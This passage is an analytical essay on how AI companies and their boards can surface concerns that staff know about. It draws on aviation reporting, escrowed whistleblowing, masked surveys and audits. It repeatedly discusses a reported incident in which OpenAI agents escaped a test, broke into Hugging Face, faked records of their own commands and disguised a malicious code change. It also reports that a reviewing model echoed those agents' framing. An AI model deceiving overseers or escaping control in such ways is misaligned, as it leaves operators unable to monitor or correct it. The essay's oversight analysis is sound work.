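Still, NASA eventually sent Starliner back empty in September 2024, and the astronauts came home in another spacecraft the following March. The arrangement therefore worked, though late and with pressure from higher up. Delaying the astronauts' return was reasonable even though Starliner landed safely, because flying them home in it would have risked two lives on a faulty propulsion system.

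NASA acknowledged in February 2026 that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. Separating engineers from a programme's budget does not protect them from the influence of a goal that the whole agency shares. The same would be true at an AI company where everyone, including the safety staff, wants to release a model before a competitor does. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* lists what NASA's safety panel thinks a technical authority needs, including adequate resources and continued support from leaders. According to NASA's announcement of the findings, the panel still counted technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges.

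### Reporting near misses without punishment

Neither of these arrangements is much help to somebody who is afraid to admit her own mistake. Aviation has the best-known remedy. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

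The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of what went wrong. Analysts can call the reporter with questions before removing identifying details. The analysts alert the authorities to urgent hazards and add many of the reports to a public database.

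The FAA does not use reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to punish people, unless they involve an accident or a crime. It also waives the fine or suspension for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and the FAA has found no other violation by them in the previous five years. This gives people a selfish reason to report, and ASRS has received more than two million reports.

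ASRS is confidential but not anonymous, so analysts can contact the reporter when a first account leaves something out. An analyst who received the evaluator's report could ask the evaluator whether the model had made false statements in other tests. The number of reports shows that people are willing to use the system, but it is hard to say how much safer it has made flying, because aircraft, training and cockpit warnings improved over the same decades. As with hospital error reports, the counts also don't show how often each problem occurs.

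An AI company could adopt ASRS's protection from punishment fairly easily. The programme manager could then correct the wrong number in her risk register without fearing for her job. Copying the rest would be harder. Pilots can trust NASA, which runs ASRS, because it can neither punish them nor compete with their airlines, and AI staff would need a host they trusted as much. Removing a pilot's name protects one person among hundreds of thousands, but perhaps five people work on a particular AI evaluation, so their manager could guess who wrote the report. A public account of how agents escaped from a test might also help other agents escape. Developers could share such reports privately, but each would reveal its weaknesses to its competitors.

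People may also misuse a protected channel to settle scores or to escape blame for something they did on purpose. ASRS limits attempts to escape blame by covering only unintentional violations. Score-settling is harder to handle because a report made out of spite can still be correct. If a rival reported the programme manager's error to embarrass her, the figure in the risk register would still be wrong. The company should therefore check the transcripts before it considers the reporter's motives, and punish only people who knowingly make false reports.

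### Waiting for a second person

Some people would speak up if they knew a colleague had the same concern. In a 2012 law review article, Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic described information escrow as a way to help them. A person deposits a report with a third party, which passes it on only if someone else deposits a matching one, so nobody has to come forward alone.

Psst, a nonprofit, offers a version of this to people who work in technology or for American government bodies. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* reported in August 2025 that it had five employees and a network of lawyers. An employee uses a personal device to deposit information or a concern in Psst's online safe, which encrypts it. She can ask to speak to a lawyer straight away or only if someone else deposits something similar. The company's name and the area of work remain readable, and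 Psst's lawyers use these labels to look for matches. When they find one, they decrypt both deposits to check, then contact each person separately. Neither learns who the other is unless both later decide to work together.

*Selfhood in the Shadows*, from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, which worked with Psst, describes a stricter design. The system confirms that the person belongs to the organisation, then keeps the report locked until enough matching reports arrive. In Psst's current service, by its own description, lawyers match deposits by hand and hold the key. The encryption doesn't stop them from reading a report early, so depositors have to trust them not to. Psst says the next version will replace manual matching with a closed algorithm. *Time* reported on a plan to use secure language models for this, so that no human would see an unmatched report, and noted that success depends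 on whether insiders trust the service enough to use it.

Escrow works better for problems that many people know about. If *k* other people know and each makes a deposit with probability *q*, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

Suppose *q* is 10%. If 29 colleagues also know that executives have been ignoring warnings about monitoring, the chance of a match is about 95%. If only two others know about the six transcripts, the chance is 19%. The evaluator could wait months for a match while customers already have the model, so she should not choose to hear from a lawyer only after a match.

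Depositing company information with an outside group is also risky, as the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI suggest. Conversations with a lawyer are confidential, but handing over internal documents may still be unsafe. An employee could reduce the risk by asking for advice before depositing any details. A company could run an escrow internally, which would avoid leaks, but staff would then have to trust that nobody in management could open it.

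Psst says that deposits should concern the public interest, and it refers many ordinary workplace disputes to employment lawyers or worker groups. It has not published enough about its results to show how often people find a match, or whether a match has led any AI company to change something.

### Channels that absorb complaints

A company can offer several of these arrangements and still ignore what people report. POGO distinguishes between channels that only inform leaders of a dissent and channels that have to resolve it. The US State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, is mainly for informing leaders. William Macomber, a senior official at the time, defended the right to dissent but said "we want to keep it in the house". Elizabeth Shackelford, a former diplomat, later compared the channel to a shredder.

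The US State Department's Dissent Channel has had successes. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes used it to complain about overlapping responsibilities for Afghanistan and Pakistan, and according to the citation for an award he later received, leaders rethought their approach. But a channel can also do harm, because an employee who files a report and trusts the process may give up other ways of preventing the problem. Thomas Boyatt, who had warned before the Turkish invasion of 1974 that American policy on Cyprus was heading for disaster, chose not to take his dissent to Congress or the press. He wrote after retiring that he had been "haunted by that decision since".

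In Harrison's interviews, the NRC's managers and staff largely agreed that the agency would keep its dissent procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing. That is a decent principle, but staff would eventually notice that the procedures had no effect on decisions and stop using them. Harrison also looked at other organisations, including the Food and Drug Administration, where an official who decides against a recommendation must explain why in a memo. The agency's survey results improved after it made differing opinions much more visible.

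A channel can be useful even if few people use it. The US Agency for International Development set one up in 2011 and promised a substantive answer within 30 days. Donald Steinberg, the deputy administrator who helped to create it, could remember only one person using it. But after the announcement, more people began to bring problems directly to his office, perhaps because they took it as a sign that he wanted to hear from them. He left in 2013 and was followed by a series of short-term replacements, and he thought the channel had probably lapsed.

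### Leaders who ask and answer

Steinberg's experience suggests that everyday silence depends a good deal on what leaders do. A 2006 study by Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed staff at 23 intensive care units for newborns and found that they felt safer where senior doctors invited and appreciated their contributions. The doctors' behaviour may have made staff feel safer, or doctors may find it easier to be appreciative in a team that already works well.

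Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant (2022) tested cause and effect more directly in *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*. They randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for feedback and others to tell their teams about criticism they had already received. A year later, sharing criticism had increased the teams' psychological safety, but asking for feedback had not. In later interviews, people said that leaders who shared criticism had kept doing so and that employees had begun to open up in return. Leaders who only asked for feedback had sometimes become defensive or failed to act on what they heard.

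This fits the distinction between staying silent out of fear and staying silent because speaking up seems futile. A vice-president who says "my door is always open" asks the evaluator to take a risk without any evidence of what will happen. Saying "last quarter an engineer told me that I had dismissed a test result too quickly, and she was right" shows the evaluator that somebody criticised the vice-president and suffered no harm. However, the study measured psychological safety and did not measure how many serious problems people reported.

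Asking for problems and then doing little about them can make things worse. In *The Effectiveness of Management-by-Walking-Around* (2015), Anita Tucker and Sara Singer reported a trial in randomly selected hospitals, where senior managers visited 56 work areas over 18 months. The managers watched the work, asked staff about problems and were supposed to help solve them. On average, the programme had a negative effect on performance, as rated by staff. Results were better in areas that began with easily solved problems, probably because staff saw more of them solved, and in areas where a senior manager was responsible for making sure problems were solved.

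An AI company might start with easy problems, such as fixing a confusing test folder within a day of someone mentioning it. The evaluator would then have a reason to expect an answer when she raises something harder. But if the company rewarded managers for the number of problems they closed, they could fix many folders without deciding what to do about the false reports.

A good answer to the evaluator can be short. The vice-president could write that she had read the six transcripts, that the launch would wait two days while someone checked the other 280, and that the evaluator should tell her if this missed the point. If the launch was going ahead anyway, the vice-president could give the reason and name the person who had accepted the risk. Answering 300 concerns a quarter at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, which a large developer can spare. Legal risk may be a bigger obstacle than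 the cost of staff time, because a clear answer leaves a written record that somebody knew about the problem and chose to go ahead.

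## How can an oversight body tell whether it is hearing what staff know?

If a board's safety committee receives no concerns from staff for three months, it may be because nothing serious went wrong. It may also be that nobody noticed a problem, that somebody noticed but didn't trust the company enough to report it, or that a report got no further than a middle manager. The committee can't tell which from the lack of reports alone. A large number of reports is hard to interpret too, since well-run hospital units can file more error reports than badly run ones.

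How much an empty inbox should worry the committee depends on how many concerns it had reason to expect. If serious problems turn up at random, at an average of *λ* a quarter, and each reaches the committee with probability *s*, the chance of an empty inbox is

e^(−*λs*)

Suppose the committee thinks there is a 10% chance that its reporting channels are broken. Broken channels deliver only 10% of concerns, and working ones deliver 80%. With an average of five problems a quarter, the inbox would be empty 2% of the time if the channels work and 61% of the time if they don't, so one silent quarter should raise the committee's suspicion from 10% to about 79%. With an average of one problem every five quarters, a silent quarter should raise it only to 11%. The committee therefore needs some idea, from a source other than the inbox, of how many problems there are.

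### Comparing two records of the same events

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works on lists of events. Suppose that automated monitoring logs 40 events in a quarter, staff report 25, and 10 appear on both lists. Staff reported a quarter of the events that the monitors caught. If they reported a quarter of all events, their 25 reports imply a total of 100:

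*N* = (40 × 25) / 10 = 100

The two lists contain 55 different events, so about 45 are missing from both. Only 10 events appear on both lists, so random variation alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 60 to 130.

Assuming that the lists are independent can cause a larger error, because monitors and people both tend to catch what is obvious. In the following example, the lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, but the true total is 200.

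| | Obvious events | Subtle events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually happened | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Monitoring logged | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Staff reported | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| On both lists | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The formula still gives 100, because most of the matches are obvious events. Applying it separately to obvious and subtle events would give the correct figures, 20 and 180, but the 180 is based on two matches, and a third would have reduced it to 120.

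The estimate can also be too high, because staff may not bother to report events they know a monitor has flagged. If there are 100 events and staff leave out half of the flagged ones they would otherwise have reported, the overlap falls to 5, staff reports fall to 20 and the estimate rises to 160. Neither calculation can include the kinds of event that both sources are bound to miss. Somebody also has to decide whether an engineer's "odd network traffic" and a monitor's "port sweep" are the same event.

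A simpler version of the method needs no estimate of the total. The committee can count how many of the 40 logged events reached it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used this kind of check on OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face break-in. They had the agents' message board and separate transcripts of what individual agents did. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were clearly about the attack, but the investigators found the writers of only three of these in the roughly 285 transcripts that OpenAI first supplied.

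OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that those transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set, which let the investigators trace 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and nearly all the others to a particular agent. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the activity. The early transcripts could have been incomplete without anyone hiding anything, because OpenAI had chosen them by searching for known signs of the intrusion. A well-meaning manager might choose what to show a board in the same way.

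The models themselves may not be a useful third source. When Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents trying to warn a human, they found between three and six that briefly considered it and none that tried.

### Asking staff without exposing them

Monitors don't record what people decided to keep to themselves. A survey can ask, but an employee who has withheld a concern out of fear may be just as afraid to admit it on a form. One remedy is to have a computer change one answer in five, chosen at random, to "yes". If 36% of the recorded answers are then "yes", the true rate *p* satisfies

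0.36 = 0.20 + 0.80*p*

so *p* is 20%. Among 100 people, about 20 of the 36 recorded "yes" answers are real and the computer produced the other 16. A manager who got hold of one person's answer could not prove that she had complained. Protection is better for rarer complaints. If only 2% of staff really answer "yes", about nine in ten recorded "yes" answers come from the computer.

This protection makes the result less precise. With 100 respondents and a true rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with 8 for a direct question. If all six members of a team answer "no", there is a 74% chance that the computer will record at least one "yes". The method is therefore better suited to a department than to the three people who know about the evaluator's transcripts.

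Heath (2024), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, traces the idea to the statistician Stanley Warner, who in 1965 had respondents use a spinner to randomise their own answers. When a computer randomises the answers, researchers call it hard garbling. Respondents then can't break the rules by mistake, but they have to believe that the computer works as described.

Masking answers also helps when acting on a complaint would reveal who made it. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) describes a game between a principal who can intervene, an agent who may be misbehaving, and a monitor who knows whether the agent is. In an AI company, these might be a board committee, a vice-president who suppresses test results, and an evaluator. The committee can't verify what the evaluator tells it. If it investigates whenever she complains and only then, any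 investigation reveals that she complained. The vice-president can therefore threaten in advance to punish her if an investigation starts, and she may not complain at all.

The solution is to investigate sometimes when nobody has complained. Suppose the vice-president thinks there is a 10% chance that the evaluator has complained, and the committee reviews every launch that draws a complaint and a random quarter of the rest. When a review begins, the probability that she complained rises only to

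0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25) ≈ 31%

An earlier version, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014), suggested getting people to complain first, then scaling up enforcement without changing how much an intervention reveals. The committee could start by reviewing 20% of launches with complaints and 5% of the others, which also gives 31%, and multiply both rates by five once complaints arrive. I doubt a committee could defend the early stage if it ignored a warning about a dangerous model. It could investigate every urgent warning from the start and still provide cover for people who complain by doing enough random reviews, though these take up the time of teams that have done nothing wrong.

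The best test of masked answers comes from a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. According to VoxDev, its senior managers wanted to know how common harassment was and to improve their personnel policies. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed 2,245 workers by phone, asking whether their direct supervisor had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually. They randomly divided the workers into nine groups and used a different combination of techniques for each (J-PAL, *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*). Some workers answered directly and others had their answers masked. For some, the interviewer first spent time building rapport, and for some the survey left out which team they belonged to.

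| Behaviour by supervisor | Rate with direct questions | Estimated rate with masked answers | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | About 14% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | About 6% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | About 7% | 271% |

Boudreau and colleagues found that direct questions missed roughly three-quarters of the physical and sexual harassment that workers reported under masking, when no answer could incriminate anyone. Building rapport made no significant difference overall, although it may have affected men and women differently. Not asking workers which team they were on didn't significantly increase reporting either, and it prevented the researchers from calculating results for each team.

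The researchers had no independent record of what supervisors had done, so they could not check the answers. All three rates rose by between 4 and 5 percentage points. This could be because the same frightened workers had been hiding all three kinds of harassment, or because masking led about one worker in twenty to answer "yes" carelessly. The averages alone are not enough to tell which. Harassment also differs from a safety concern in that the victim usually knows it has happened.

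Victims were often the only ones in their team, so under information escrow many of them would have waited indefinitely for a matching report.

An AI company could use masked answers in the anonymous surveys that the EU's code of practice already suggests. To help the committee interpret a lack of reports, the survey could ask staff whether they noticed a serious safety problem that quarter, whether they kept one from people who could act on it, and whether they reported one and got no answer. If almost nobody noticed a problem while the monitors logged dozens, staff probably need better training or more time to read transcripts. If many noticed problems and kept quiet, they may be afraid to report them or believe that reporting is futile. If many reported problems that never reached the committee, the reporting process is failing somewhere between staff and the committee. The committee would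 still not know what any of the problems were.

### Timing the path of old concerns

A past incident can show where concerns get stuck. An auditor starts with the harm, works back to the first person who saw a sign of it, and measures how long each step took. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in is detailed enough for part of such an audit, and gives some times to the minute.

| Interval in 2026 | From | To | Length |
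|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' first note to first known staff sighting | 12 May | About 26 May | About 14 days |
| First sighting to a security incident | About 26 May | 5 July | About 40 days |
| Network alert to a security incident | 27 June | 5 July | 8 days |
| Alert about OpenAI's own systems to first steps to stop the runs | 12:03 on 19 July | 17:37 on 19 July | About 5½ hours |
| First sighting to an answer for the team that reported it | Unknown | Unknown | Unpublished |

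The same company took 40 days in one case and an afternoon in another. The July alert concerned unusual use of identities and permissions on OpenAI's own network, which security staff would recognise as their responsibility, while the May sighting was of a model behaving oddly. Averaging the two times would hide this difference. The last row also matters, because a team that raised something in May and heard nothing would have had less reason to try again in June. It isn't publicly known whether the team told anyone.

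Average response times are also misleading if the auditor leaves out concerns that are still waiting for an answer. Suppose staff raise ten concerns, and managers answer four of them after two days each but still haven't answered the other six after 60 days. The average is two days if the auditor counts only answered concerns, but the median for all ten is more than 60 days. A manager who knows the committee watches these figures can also improve them by sending quick, empty replies, so somebody has to read a sample of the replies.

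Starting from incidents also makes warnings look more reliable than they were, because the auditor sees only the warnings that turned out to matter and not the similar ones that came to nothing. A fairer audit would add a random selection of concerns that managers closed without any later harm. Messages and logs from the time are more reliable than people's memories, since after a disaster some will sincerely recall having been worried all along and others will have good reason to forget. The person who first noticed the problem may also have dismissed it, and she will be more helpful to the auditor if the company has promised not to punish honest misjudgements.

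Few AI companies say who would do this work. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks and gave seven of them 0% for involving internal auditors, though a company may have auditors that its framework doesn't mention. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also 0%, and only Anthropic described such a post in any detail.

### Letting outsiders see the records

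Outsiders can check a company's own account, provided they have access to its records and staff. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI published its own.

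OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators kept stating in their drafts that the data looked incomplete, and OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more. On the last visit they learned that agents had faked some of the records of their own commands, which an earlier automated search for deception had missed. At least 96 transcripts contained such fakes, all apparently small tests. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the data that exposed the gaps in its first selection.

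OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, which may be why Fortune reported that the investigation covered only the final week. The limits on subject matter were more important for internal reporting. The seven agreed questions were about the models: which ones took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were out of scope. The on-call staff's advice on 27 June not to stop the run therefore fell within the agreed dates but outside the agreed questions. The nine people interviewed were researchers looking into the incident, and may not have included anyone who had seen the early signs.

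Even so, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) found the outsiders' work far more revealing than OpenAI's own report.

Some transcripts also ran to millions of tokens (fragments of text), so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to review them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had deliberately given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-sounding description. An oversight body that uses AI to summarise staff concerns could likewise receive summaries that accept innocent explanations too readily.

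OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty. The investigators said at the top of the report that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings, but admitted they had worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their drafting decisions. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, praised OpenAI for inviting the investigators but objected that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw".

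That objection seems right to me, but a board could partly address it without waiting for a new law. The committee could choose the investigators, agree the questions and receive the first draft, instead of leaving this to the managers whose decisions are under review. The committee would still be part of the company, but it would have less to defend than those managers.

Investigators should also choose carefully whom they interview. If three people out of 300 know about a problem, nine random interviews have only a 9% chance of including at least one of them. It is better to use the logs to find out who answered each alert, interview those people without their managers present, and let anyone else ask for a meeting. Staff will need written assurance that they may speak, particularly at OpenAI, which dismissed METR's technical contact in October for reasons that remain in dispute.

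### Comments on a launch decision

All four checks can apply to a single decision as well as to a company's reporting in general. Suppose the evaluator's company prepares a safety report before each launch and sends it to the board committee. The people whose tests it describes could see the draft and attach comments in their own words. These comments could be modelled on the statement about redactions in Wijk and colleagues' report. The evaluator, not the programme manager, would write one line: "This summary leaves out nothing important to my finding", or "It leaves out the false reports". She would have caught both the missing facts and the change from 6 of 120 transcripts to 6 of 400.

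Like an empty inbox, an empty comment box is ambiguous, so the form should make contributors choose between "accurate", "inaccurate" and "I haven't had time to check". If eight of ten testers choose the last option, the committee learns that the launch may be rushed, even though nobody has objected. People may tick "accurate" without reading, so the committee could also compare a few test notes from each launch with the report itself. If 50 notes contain a serious reservation and only 15 of those reservations appear in the committee's papers, the committee is seeing 30% of them.

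The committee needs a fuller record of disagreement than "some staff raised concerns". It should get the objection as the dissenter wrote it, the best reply to it, the name of the person who decided, and what each side expects to happen after launch. Staff who fear exposure could leave out their names, although this may not protect them in a small team. The predictions would let the committee check later who was right. If serious problems followed 6 of 20 launches with a recorded dissent (30%) and 10 of 200 without one (5%), dissents would be a useful warning. The comparison would understate their value if managers had taken extra precautions after the dissents, and could overstate it if people watched the disputed launches more closely and so found more problems.

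A safety group that recommended a launch should not decide whether the committee sees the evaluator's objection. The group has already judged the evidence good enough, and accepting the objection would mean admitting to its superiors that it approved something it should have questioned. Even entirely honest members may see her point as one they have already answered. They should still write the reply, because they know the case better than anyone.

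OpenAI's policy partly allows for this, since its compliance team can take a concern to the board's committee as well as to the Safety Advisory Group. After the break-in, OpenAI said its repairs and investigation had also gone through these established governance processes. There is no public evidence that the advisory group had approved the evaluation set-up that failed. But if an employee thinks the group misjudged a model or its safeguards, compliance staff can still send the complaint to the group alone. It would be safer to send a copy to the board committee at the same time. The committee's members are part-time, so they would need someone who works for the committee and had no part in the approval to read it for them.
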